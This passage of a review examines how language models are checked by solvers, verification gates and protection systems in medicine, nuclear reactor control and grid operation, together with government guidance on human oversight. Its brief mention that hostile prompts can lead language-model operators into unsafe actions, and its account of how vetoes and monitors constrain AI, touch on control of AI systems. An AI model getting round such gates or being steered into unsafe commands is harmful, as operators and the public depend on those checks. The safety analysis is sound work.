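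In 2025, Alex Goodell and colleagues published a study in *npj Digital Medicine* that gave language models clinical calculators to call. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports that without the calculators, ChatGPT was wrong in about a third of trials across 48 calculation tasks. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* reports that purpose-built calculators cut the share of wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on GPT, and from 88% to 16% for agents based on Llama. The calculators also worked better than reference documents or a general code interpreter. The Llama agents still failed more than three times as often as the GPT agents, probably because they were worse at choosing a calculator or entering the inputs.

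### Results from 2026

Much of the difficulty in MedCalc-Bench was remembering formulas. When Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, added each calculator's formula and rules to the prompt, the accuracy of the mid-range model GLM-4.6V rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. GPT-5.2, with search and other tools, then solved 140 of the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V had failed with its best prompt. If GPT-5.2 could also solve every case that GLM-4.6V got right, its overall accuracy would be 94.7%. Of its 58 failures, 29 looked like the model's own mistakes, 19 were due to problems with the benchmark, and 10 were ambiguous.

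Krohn-Grimberghe also found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's official calculators. In one, a misspelling of "liver disease" meant that patients with the condition got no points for it. Even a calculator written by people needs testing before anyone trusts it.

Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the 55 calculators. It looked up the rules for each one and wrote a Python program, which it could repair up to four times after failures on eight training cases. Qwen3-8B, a small model that a hospital could run on its own computers, then extracted the inputs from each note. The pipeline answered 86.7% of 1,100 test cases from a corrected benchmark correctly. A trained version of Qwen3-8B scored 69.5% when it answered directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had scored 86.2% in Anthropic's own test by writing Python as it went, so the pipeline's advantage is over small models working alone.

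The pipeline got 146 cases wrong. In 80 of them the model had extracted at least one input incorrectly, and in the other 66 the error was in the generated program or its handling of dates, units or rounding. One program, meant to convert a dose of the steroid hydrocortisone to its equivalent in dexamethasone, another steroid, searched for "cortisone" first, found it inside "hydrocortisone", and used cortisone's conversion factor instead. The result was 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg, almost a fifth too low. *AgentMD* shows a similar weakness on a larger scale. Its system built more than 2,000 calculators from the abstracts of medical papers, and a sample of 100 passed 91.6% of their tests.

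Ocampo Osorio and colleagues instead tested a library of 22 handwritten calculators, which covered 440 of 1,100 cases. Given the correct inputs, the library was right in all 440. When Qwen2.5-32B extracted the inputs, the library was right in 97.5% of them. It gave no answer in the other 660 cases. They recommend using a verified calculator where one exists, letting the model write a program where none does, and declining to answer where neither is trustworthy.

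### Formula, input, unit and arithmetic

The 87-year-old's clearance can be miscalculated in several ways. The correct value is 25.2, and any result of 30 or more would double his dose.

| Error | Example | Clearance (mL/min) | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | Ideal weight used instead of actual weight | 31.3 | A check of the weight rule |
| Wrong input | Creatinine of 1.1 from an earlier admission | 32.1 | A check of the date |
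| Wrong unit | Creatinine of 124 µmol/L entered as mg/dL | 0.3 | A range check |
| Wrong unit | Weight of 106 pounds entered as 106 kg, which the calculator adjusts to 78.2 kg | 41.1 | A unit check |
| Wrong arithmetic | 2,544 ÷ 100.8 given as 35.2 | 35.2 | A calculator |

A general code interpreter removes only arithmetic errors. When Ocampo Osorio and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B the correct formula and inputs, it was right in 83.5% of cases calculating in text and 90.5% writing a program. Without the formula and inputs, its programs were right in only 44.7% of cases. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B's gain from writing programs was not statistically significant.

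A purpose-built calculator also contains the formula, so the model doesn't have to remember it. The model still has to choose the right calculator, and *MedCalc-Pro* (2026) points out that one patient may need several and that clinicians may not say which. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 118 deliberately vague requests, such as one asking how much risk a patient faced without naming a score. The models had to search a database of patient records, choose the calculators and work out the results. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, but on average it chose only 67% of the right calculators, retrieved 71% of the necessary data and got 34% of its results right.

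The models in that test could run Python, but GPT-5 did so only 0.06 times per task on average. More tool use did not solve the problem by itself. Zhu and colleagues trained CalcMate-30B to use tools heavily, and it ran Python about eight times per task, but only 20% of its results were right, compared with 27% for GPT-5.

Some inputs have to be inferred from the record. In another of Zhong and colleagues' cases, a man with chest pain needed a HEART score, which estimates the risk of a serious heart problem. The note did not state that he had high cholesterol, but it listed atorvastatin, a drug that lowers it. The small model did not make the inference, so the score came out as 4 instead of 5. Both are valid scores, so a range check would not detect the error.

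Range checks do catch some mix-ups. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues saw a model use a patient's heart rate as the breathing rate. A range check could catch that error, because 80 breaths a minute would be far too fast for a resting adult. They also found that models invented unit conversions for values that didn't need them. Zhong and colleagues have the model return each measurement with its unit and leave any conversion to the program. That would catch the weight in pounds if the note gave the unit. If the note gives only "weight 106", the system should request the unit.

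### Dose limits between the model and the patient

Some dose limits are simple enough to write as fixed rules. The US label for Extra Strength Tylenol, a brand of the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol), allows 1,000 mg every six hours and no more than 3,000 mg in 24 hours. Someone who takes 1,000 mg at 8 am, 2 pm and 8 pm has waited long enough for another dose at 2 am, but that dose would bring the 24-hour total to 4,000 mg. A gate therefore has to check the dose, the interval and the running total separately.

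Language models often apply such rules wrongly. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, asked eight models 230 questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. Depending on the model, they approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses the rules prohibited. GPT-4o-mini, for example, approved 2,000 mg twice a day because it checked the total against a general daily maximum of 4,000 mg and overlooked the limit on a single dose. The newest model in the test, GPT-5.6-terra, approved 14.9% of prohibited doses.

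Changing the prompt improved some results but worsened others. A reminder to check the dose, timing and missing information stopped GPT-5.4-mini from approving any prohibited dose, but lowered its overall accuracy from 62.2% to 30.9% because it became too reluctant to give a definite answer. Adding the label's rules made all eight models more accurate, but six of them became worse at noticing when a question lacked essential information.

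Kousar and colleagues also tested fixed code without a language model, which searched each question for drug names, amounts and times, then applied the rules. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions and answered 13 of those correctly, because people rarely describe their last few doses in a form that a simple text search can parse. An obvious next step is to have a model extract the doses and times and have code apply the limits.

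Sarkar (2026), in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, placed a gate between a language model and an insulin pump, using simulated patients. Too much insulin can cause a dangerous fall in blood glucose, and too little lets it climb. The system works as follows:

1. Code describes the patient's recent glucose readings, insulin and meals in a structured prompt.
2. A small language model proposes a dose and explains it. It learned to do this by imitating another neural network that controls insulin.
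3. Code estimates how much insulin is still active from earlier doses. If the new dose would exceed the patient's limit, the code reduces it. With a limit of 4 units and 2.5 still active, a proposal of 3 units becomes 1.5.
4. If glucose is already low and falling fast, for example below 100 mg/dL and dropping by more than 2 mg/dL a minute, the code blocks everything except the slow background supply.
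5. Another program compares the dose with the explanation. If the model proposes a large dose but writes that glucose is falling rapidly, the system discards the proposal, switches to a preset low background rate and alerts a person.

The language model produces the dose itself, so this system is not solver-grounded. The gate also reduces some doses instead of rejecting them, which is reasonable for a pump because the patient always needs some insulin.

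In ten simulated adults, the version based on Llama 3.1 kept glucose in the target range 73.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for a conventional method. But its rate of extreme glucose levels, below 40 or above 600 mg/dL, was 1.60%, compared with 0.35%. In ten simulated adolescents, it did worse than the conventional method on both measures, with 64.3% of the time in range compared with 70.2%, and a 1.48% rate of extreme levels compared with zero. The conventional method had an advantage because it used information about meals. Even so, the gate did not prevent dangerous glucose levels. Its dose limits guard against too much insulin but not too little, and it can't remove insulin that the pump has already delivered.

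A check that changes values can also introduce errors. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) tested software that reads prescriptions and then searches the text near each drug's name for its dosing numbers. Across three versions, this search caused seven of the eight dosing errors on correctly named drugs. In one case, it picked up the frequency from the line for metformin, which the patient took twice a day, and changed atorvastatin from once a day to twice. If the code had rejected the mismatch instead, a person could have checked the prescription.

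A gate that only compares numbers with limits would not catch a missing dose, so it should also require a dose, a unit and a frequency for every drug. In an example from *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 recommended amoxicillin "at standard dosing" for a 17 kg child with an ear infection. The right dose was 80 to 90 mg per kilogram a day, or 1,360 to 1,530 mg a day.

Hospital software already warns about doses and drug interactions, but frequent false alarms can lead staff to ignore it. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) presents PharmGraph-Auditor, which keeps numerical limits in a database that a language model consults when reviewing a prescription. The system scored 13.4% higher than traditional software on F1, a measure that penalises both missed problems and false alarms.

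### Which formula, and for which patient

A drug label may not specify how to calculate kidney function. *Renoprotective vs. Antihypertensive Dosing of Renin–Angiotensin System Inhibitors in Chronic Kidney Disease* examined the official product information for 282 blood-pressure medicines in Poland. Of these, 190 based dose changes on creatinine clearance, but only three specified the Cockcroft-Gault equation, and none specified which body weight to use. For the 87-year-old, the choice of body weight alone can move the result from one side of 30 to the other. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) shows instructions that a language model drafted for the same equation. They cover overweight patients but omit the rules for everyone else, including this man, who is underweight.

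Formulas also go out of date. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues compared the 55 calculators in the benchmark with the medical literature and had concerns about 16 of them. Current guidelines have replaced four, yet models still score points on the benchmark for reproducing the old results. A hospital therefore needs to record which version of a formula its calculator uses and who is responsible for updating it.

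A calculation can also be arithmetically correct but use an equation that doesn't apply to the patient. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots about a 25-year-old, 60 kg woman with sudden kidney failure, whose creatinine had risen from 1.5 to 3.0 mg/dL in a day. Using the latest value, the Cockcroft-Gault equation gives a clearance of about 27 mL/min, which would pass any reasonable range check. But she has passed no urine for 24 hours, so her kidneys are clearing almost nothing. The estimate is wrong because the equation assumes a steady creatinine level, and hers is still rising.

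In mid-2025, six investigators gave the free versions of six chatbots this case and two about children on continuous dialysis. On average, 63% of the recommended antibiotic doses agreed with the investigators' reading of the literature. Agreement ranged from 28% for Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a service built for clinicians. The answers also changed when the same person repeated a prompt. For ChatGPT, the highest daily dose was on average nearly six times the lowest.

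In one answer, Claude advised 320 to 400 mg a day of the antibiotic meropenem for a 10 kg child on dialysis, and converted this to 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour. The hourly figure is ten times too high for that daily dose, an error that code could detect by redoing the conversion. But correcting it would still leave the daily dose at less than half the recommended 800 to 1,200 mg. Detecting the underdose would need a separate check based on the right dose for a child on that type of dialysis, and Hambrick and colleagues found little published evidence for one.

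Such cases need someone who knows the patient and the drug. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* notes that Chinese rules make pharmacists the main reviewers of prescriptions. It also cites a study by Ong and colleagues in which a language model and a physician together found more medication errors than either did alone. The reviewer needs to see the inputs as well as the result. A pharmacist shown only "Clearance 27 mL/min, dose within limits" would have no reason to question the woman's prescription, but would have one if the report also included both creatinine values and her urine output.

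## Nuclear reactor operation and the protection system

Some reactor faults develop within seconds, so nuclear plants have equipment that shuts the reactor down automatically, without waiting for a person or for the software that normally runs the plant. Researchers have begun to add language models and other learned models to reactor control, but the work described here used simulations and an electrically heated test rig, not a working reactor.

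### The layers of control

When an atom of nuclear fuel splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Power stays level when each split leads, on average, to exactly one more. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them into the core lowers the power and withdrawing them raises it.

The control system adjusts rods, pumps and valves to hold power and temperature at the values the operators have set. The operators follow written procedures for starting up, changing power and responding to alarms. The protection system is separate from the control system and the operators. It measures quantities such as power, temperature and pressure, and shuts the reactor down if one of them crosses a fixed limit. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, and the protection system cuts the current so that they drop in. A loss of electrical power also releases the rods, so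 the design is fail-safe.

Suppose the control system holds the coolant at 300 °C. At 310 °C an alarm sounds and the operators follow a procedure, and at 320 °C the protection system shuts the reactor down. A verification gate would check a command before it took effect, whereas the protection system responds to the state of the plant. It can therefore respond to the effects of a bad command that the gate let through, or of a broken pump when nobody has given a command.

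A reactor is still dangerous after shutdown because radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% of full power. Something has to keep removing that heat.

### Three designs

*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as an adviser. *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) trains one to write control-rod commands. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which no learned model is allowed to decide what is safe.

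| Design | Source of the numbers | Check | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A digital twin makes forecasts, and GPT-4o does any further arithmetic | None on the advice; a separate controller keeps the safety interlocks | An electrically heated rig without nuclear fuel |
| Rod commands | The language model | A simulator scores each command after carrying it out | A simulator |
| GURU | Learned models propose actions, and a physics model calculates their effects | The physics model can veto an action, with a conventional protection system behind it | Parts ran in simulation, but the veto is still a plan |

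### Advice from GPT-4o

Lim and colleagues built a rig at Texas A&M University that imitates how heat moves through a small reactor. Four electric heaters with a total power of 15.7 kW warm the first of three linked fluid loops, and a motor moves a dummy control rod. The digital twin combines a physics program with a neural network.

When an operator asks a question, ordinary code adds the current readings and the twin's forecast to the prompt. The prompt also includes the temperature limits, 80 °C for the coolant and 200 °C for the heaters. GPT-4o then writes advice that appears on a dashboard. The software has a place for a list of calculation tools, but the researchers left it empty.

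In the published example, the rig is idle and the operator asks about raising its electrical output to 1.89 kW, a figure the software estimates from the heat because the rig doesn't generate electricity. The twin forecasts maximum temperatures of 37.7 °C in the first coolant loop and 90.2 °C in the heaters, which are 42.3 and 109.8 °C below their limits. Lim and colleagues report that GPT-4o calculated appropriate safety margins and recommended moving in steps of 5% with 30-second pauses. The response they print includes neither the margins nor that recommendation, and tells the operator to stay below the two limits and move the rod gradually.

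GPT-4o also misread the situation. It compared the idle rig with the forecast for after the increase and concluded that the heaters were "not operating at the required power level", although nobody had turned them up yet. The temperatures it quoted were correct, so the response would have passed a faithfulness check on the numbers.

The forecast also has errors. Compared with the real rig at 5 kW of heating, the twin's temperatures were off by 3.15 °C on average and were consistently too low. This bias reduces safety margins, although Lim and colleagues call it conservative and say it enhances them. If the twin forecasts a coolant temperature of 77 °C, which is 3 °C below the limit, and the true temperature is 4 °C higher, the coolant will pass its limit even though the operator has read that it will stay below.

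This one exchange is the main evidence about the advice itself. Lim and colleagues also fed GPT-4o faulty readings, such as negative flow rates, and report that it flagged them, but they give no success rate. The interlocks are the stronger safeguard because they don't depend on the advice being right.

### Six numbers for the control rods

The model that Lee and colleagues trained is a learned controller, not an interface, because it produces the command itself without a solver. It has 360 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and its input and output are numbers written as text. Given the present power and the target, it writes a position, a time and a speed for each of two groups of control rods, called banks.

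The researchers generated training examples with KOMODO, an open-source simulator of a pressurised-water reactor. The model first learned what valid commands look like, then how to match them to changes in power. In each test, KOMODO carried out the model's command unchanged and calculated the final power. The researchers ran 2,000 tests on each version of the model.

| Training examples | Final power within 5% of target | Within 1% |
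|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.9% | 6.0% |
| 10,000 | 83.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 97.4% | 92.0% |

The best version missed the 5% band in 53 runs. Nearly all of these misses came from commands that moved both banks at once, which succeeded in only 23 of 75 attempts. No run was off by more than 10%, but the 53 misses contradict the paper's claim that the worst error was under 2%. At the same miss rate, a plant that changed power once a day would miss the band about ten times a year.

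In these tests, KOMODO scored each command only after carrying it out, so it was not a verification gate. Lee and colleagues suggest that operators could have the model propose dozens of commands and simulate them all before choosing one, so that the simulator could reject the bad ones. However, the test checks only the final power, so a command that took the reactor from 80% to 115% before it settled at 100% would count as a success, even though the protection system might shut a real reactor down at the peak.

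A simple rule that moves the rods in proportion to the desired change, with six settings for different kinds of change, succeeded in 75.8% of runs. Most of its failures occurred in large power reductions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that stronger conventional methods exist, but they have not yet compared their model with them. One candidate is bisection, which Grid-Mind uses to find grid capacity. Inserting a bank further should normally lower the power, so a program could find the right position this way. With 180 possible steps, that would take about eight simulator runs.

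The starting position of the rods also matters. In the main tests, the two rod banks always started in the same positions. The researchers trained another version on two starting arrangements, one the reverse of the other. It succeeded in 99.6% of runs from the original arrangement and 90.3% from the reverse, where its largest error was 21.2%. They have not tested the model with failed sensors or abnormal plant conditions, and they describe it as one possible component of a protected system, not a safety solution by itself.

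### GURU's division of authority

GURU is a platform from the company MSBAI that also covers aircraft design and satellite tracking. Its language models translate people's requests into a structured format and help them review evidence. Other learned models propose actions. For a reactor, the design has three tiers:

1. Learned models propose and rank actions, such as turning the control drums. These are cylinders around the core with one side that absorbs neutrons.
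2. Software compares the predicted state of the reactor with the live measurements. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, it demotes the proposal.
3. A simplified physics model simulates about 100 variations of the action and vetoes it if it would break a hard limit, for instance on fuel temperature.

A high ranking from the learned model can't compensate for breaking a limit. Suppose the fuel temperature limit is 900 °C and the model's top-ranked action is predicted to bring the fuel to 890 °C. If simulated variations range from 870 to 915 °C, a strict veto would reject the action. A conventional protective system takes over and the software alerts a human when an action would break a hard limit or the reactor leaves the conditions for which engineers have certified the physics model. This design extends the Simplex idea with more tiers.

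As with EVAgent's 100 successes, even 100 passes out of 100 would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The limits therefore need their own margin, and the physics model needs proven error bounds.

No part of this design has controlled a real reactor. Grosvenor and colleagues call the veto a research target, and their reactor results concern other parts of the design. OpenMC, a program that simulates neutrons, calculated the multiplication factor of a Chinese test reactor. A factor of exactly 1 means a steady chain reaction. The calculated value was 1.01369 and the measured value was 1.01310, a difference well within the accepted band of 0.005. A simplified controller also followed power targets in simulation, and an anomaly detector responded to disturbances that the researchers had added to microreactor data. These results support the physics and the monitoring, but they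 don't show that the veto would block a dangerous command.

GURU's strongest evidence comes from its other applications. In one airflow simulation, a learned model gave its chosen settings a confidence of 0.90, but the calculation then diverged, so running the solver revealed an error that the confidence score had not.

### Faults that the backup shares

A fallback helps only if it still works when the main system has failed. Protection systems often have four channels, each with its own sensors, and shut the reactor down when any two detect a breach. Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, independently of the others. The system misses a breach only if at least three channels fail together, and the chance of that is about four in a billion.

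Now suppose all four channels run the same program, and a programming error disables them all once in 100,000 demands. The chance of a missed breach is then about 2,500 times higher. Engineers call such an error a common-cause fault. A fifth identical channel would not help, because it would contain the same error. A backup of a different design that fails once in 1,000 demands would cut the risk from the programming error to one in 100 million, provided the two designs fail independently.

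Those rates are invented for the example, and real ones are hard to obtain. Grosvenor and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Liu and Ma of Idaho National Laboratory, which found that software faults shared by identical copies are the main common-cause concern in digital control systems. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of such a fault, so the usual defence is to build the backup differently from the primary system.

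Systems that run different code can still fail together if they share a sensor. If the fuel is at 930 °C but the sensor reads 880 °C, the reading will not cause the controller to reduce power. A physics model that starts from the same reading may wrongly predict that a power increase is safe, and a protection system that uses it will not act even though the fuel is above the 900 °C limit. A shared power supply or clock can also cause systems to fail together. If one language model checks another's proposals and both were trained on similar data, the checker can make the same mistake as the proposer.

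GURU's learned models and its physics model could also share a fault, because the learned models would train on data from the same detailed simulations that set the physics model's bounds. If those simulations contained a wrong material property, both the proposal and the veto could be wrong in the same way. The conventional fallback would protect against this only if it had its own sensors and took its limits from a separate analysis. US design criteria already require enough separation between the control and protection systems that the protection system still works if a control component fails.

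### When the command link fails

Microreactors are small reactors that companies hope to install at remote sites, some without a resident crew. Grosvenor and colleagues expect their microreactor to run by itself for periods while a person supervises from a distance and can shut it down. If the communication link fails, that person can no longer intervene.

A hypothetical 100 kW reactor heats and powers an isolated base, running at 60 kW under the supervision of a control centre 500 km away. The centre sends a signal every second to confirm the connection. After 30 seconds without one, the reactor's own computer switches to a mode its designers prepared in advance.

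The normal control system can safely hold the reactor at the power the operator last approved, or lower the power if the base needs less. Cooling, monitoring and record-keeping should continue. But the control system shouldn't exceed the approved power, restart the reactor after a shutdown, change its own limits or ignore a sensor it has classified as faulty. Each of those actions could remove a margin of safety while nobody was able to object.

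People should decide before the reactor starts how long it can run without the link. An immediate shutdown is simple, but it could leave the base without heat in winter. A longer period gives engineers time to restore the link, but faults could develop unseen in the meantime. The designers might allow six hours and then have the reactor shut itself down.

Suppose part of the cooling system fails in the third hour and the fuel temperature climbs. The controller reduces power too slowly, and the local protection system shuts the reactor down when the temperature reaches the fixed limit. GURU's design also calls for an alert to a human, but no alert can get through, so the shutdown must be complete without one. This includes removing the remaining heat, about 3.6 kW at first, preferably by natural air flow, which needs no pump. The control centre should treat the silence as an alarm and try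 a second route, such as a satellite phone at the base.

When the link returns, an order to raise power to 80 kW, sent just before the outage, might arrive hours late at a reactor with damaged cooling. Commands therefore need to expire, as approval tokens do in the Greek grid assistant, and an operator should review the reactor's records before sending new commands.

Lim and colleagues used GPT-4o on OpenAI's servers, so an outage could cut off both the adviser and the supervisor. Lee and colleagues trained a model small enough to run on site, but only for single changes of power in normal conditions. Tests with hostile prompts have generally shown that language models acting as operators can be led into unsafe actions, which is another reason not to give them access to the protection system.

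### The US regulator's position

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has examined AI and remote operation separately. In June 2023 it began to assess whether its existing rules suit AI, and it published the final report, known as the gap assessment, in October 2024. The Southwest Research Institute carried out the analysis, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Matt Dennis, a data scientist at the NRC, explained in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (2025) that the assessment looked for places where the agency might need new or revised regulations, guidance or procedures. It found eight categories of potential gap (Dennis, *Artificial Intelligence Preparedness*, 2025). Dennis considers the existing rules fairly flexible, and said the harder question was how to verify that an AI system is explainable enough to meet them (Nextgov, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to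 examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, 2025).

Grosvenor and colleagues read more into the assessment. By their account, it expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles and warns about unfamiliar inputs, opaque models and the lack of a known right answer to test against. They write in their abstract that nuclear guidance "now requires" a design like theirs. This is too strong because a gap assessment identifies possible rule changes but does not impose them. They later acknowledge that their sources differ in legal status and do not form a single certification system.

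The NRC published the proposed microreactor rule on May 1, 2026. The NRC's *Proposed Part 57* describes it as a faster licensing route for reactors with simple designs and low potential radiological consequences. Applicants could include features for remote or autonomous operation, and the rule would adjust staffing requirements to reflect operators' smaller role. One licensed operator might oversee a fleet, according to Power Magazine. The NRC invited comments on remote and autonomous operation until June 15 (Beveridge & Diamond, *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, 2026).

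The proposal was apparently not yet final in late October. In *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, Hale (2026) describes a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order that also called for faster microreactor licensing.

The NRC's summary of Part 57 does not mention AI. A reactor can run autonomously with conventional controls, and the case for allowing this rests largely on how little harm the reactor could cause if those controls failed. According to the summary, applicants can also propose their own fitness-for-duty programmes (covering matters such as alcohol and fatigue) where "operator action is not safety critical". By the same reasoning, an applicant who wanted to use a language model would have a much easier case if the reactor stayed safe whatever the model did, because the NRC would not then need to judge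 the model's reliability.

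## Government guidance and the work of human operators

Most of the designs described so far leave the last decision to a person, such as a grid operator, a signalling engineer or a pharmacist. Governments have begun to address that person's role in guidance and law. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary joint advice from nine agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, the Australian Signals Directorate and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Operational technology means programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, such as the controllers in a power station.

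### From field devices to business networks

The agencies sort uses of AI by their place in the Purdue Model, a common scheme that arranges a site's equipment in levels, from the machinery at the bottom to the office network at the top.

| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
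| 2 | Supervisory systems and displays for one process | Models that spot early signs of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide supervisory systems | Maintenance predictions and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve business processes |

Predictive models, which learn from measurements to forecast or classify, are typically used at levels 0 to 3. Language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. This describes common practice and does not prohibit using language models at lower levels.

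Grid-Mind would fit at level 4 or 5, because planners carry out connection studies long before anyone switches on the new equipment. The Greek assistant is harder to place because it supports operators' decisions, which the agencies list under level 3, but does so with a language model.

The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI a persistent connection back in. An assistant with only read tools can work this way because its digital twin can run on a copy of the measurements. A write tool needs a connection into the network, which an attacker could also use.

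### The warning about safety decisions

CISA and its partners write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", where OT means operational technology and "safety" means physical safety. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that it can produce plausible but false information that misleads the people making decisions.

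A solver and gate remove much of the second problem. If the gate treats a missing tool result as a failure, an invented figure such as Grid-Mind's 127 MW never reaches the operator. The first problem is harder to remove, because a model's mistake can determine a decision that a person formally makes. Suppose an operator asks whether a crew can take line 12 out of service at 6 pm, and the model simulates 5 pm, when demand is lower. The solver reports no overload, the gate passes the result, and the operator orders the outage based on a simulation of the wrong hour.

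The agencies also caution that language models' responses involve randomness, that AI systems may be too slow for equipment with strict timing, and that auditors may find the systems' decisions difficult to trace. A solver returns the same numbers for the same input, but the model can still give it a different input the next time.

### Where the solver and gate fall short

The agencies hold people responsible for physical safety, whatever tools they use. In a solver-and-gate system, those people include the engineers who set the gate's limits and maintain the network model, as well as the operator at the screen. The agencies also advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a person in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. A gate can stop a bad command immediately, but only if the command breaks a condition that someone wrote down.

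The agencies' advice on fail-safe mechanisms is that AI-enabled processes should be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual work, and that incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Even if an assistant avoids a false statement by replying "no verified answer", the operator may still need to know about line 12. The Greek assistant's operators could return to the ordinary dashboard. The gate needs a plan too, and should block results if it crashes.

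The design follows the guidance most closely on monitoring. The agencies ask operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI components, and to record the AI's actions under an identity separate from any human user's. An audit trail of tool calls provides most of this. The agencies also ask operators to understand how the number of false alarms compares with the number of real events, which a log alone doesn't show.

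That comparison matters because real events are rare. Suppose a classifier predicts which of 1,000 possible outages would cause an overload, and only 10 would. If it catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, it produces about 59 warnings, of which about 50, or 85%, are false. The agencies warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error. A gate can reduce the number of false alarms by running a power-flow calculation on each flagged outage before showing it to anyone.

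The design does not address operators' manual skills. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, and may miss critical information that the AI has missed. They recommend training people to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or a voltage reading, and to know what to do when the output is invalid. A gate that works well may make this checking harder to sustain, because it gives operators fewer reasons to do it.

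The agencies also advise owners to consider whether an established technology already meets the need. The NSA's announcement of the guidance (NSA, 2025) advises integrating AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

### The European Union's oversight duty

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes human oversight compulsory for systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can, as appropriate:

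- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The last item takes little effort for an assistant that only answers questions, but stopping an assistant with write tools isn't always safe. If a repair requires opening one line and then closing another, stopping between the two steps could leave the grid weaker than before. The designer would have to decide in advance which sequences of steps the system must finish once it starts them.

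This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It was postponed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only the one on quality management had appeared, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

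McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt from the duty unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. The amending law also extends this exemption to new units of an existing model. A utility could therefore install another copy of an older assistant in 2028 without the oversight features that a new product would need.

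### Whether a grid assistant counts as high-risk

An electricity system falls under the duty only if it is a "safety component". The amended law defines this as a component whose purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. Its preamble excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or better performance. McCann FitzGerald notes that the organisation using the system must also be designated a critical entity by its government.

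One of the European Commission's draft examples, published in May 2026, describes AI that warns a control centre of a likely outage so that the operator can shift load. The Commission places this AI outside the high-risk class because it is one precaution among several and does not act by itself. The Commission also says that a wrong warning would not create an outage. This is true of a false alarm, but an assistant can also wrongly report that losing line 12 would be harmless, and an operator who believed it might skip a precaution. The Commission's stronger argument is that the grid has other safeguards.

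By contrast, McCann FitzGerald lists another draft example as high-risk, a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. But the Commission also says that anomaly detection has no direct safety function when it flags anomalies for a human operator to check. An assistant that answers questions about line 12 could fit either description. Its classification depends largely on the purpose its provider declares, so two companies could sell nearly identical software under different obligations.

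Even when the duty of human oversight applies, compliance may show little about how well people catch errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a screen has a "Reject" button, but it would take an experiment to show whether operators press it when they should.

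Responsibility is also split between the company that builds a system and the organisation that uses it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division does not match the causes of automation bias. For example, a software company designs the approval screen, but the utility using it decides how many requests one operator handles in a shift.

### How often people accept wrong advice

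The clearest experiments on professionals come from medicine. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Despite their training, these doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations contained no planted errors.

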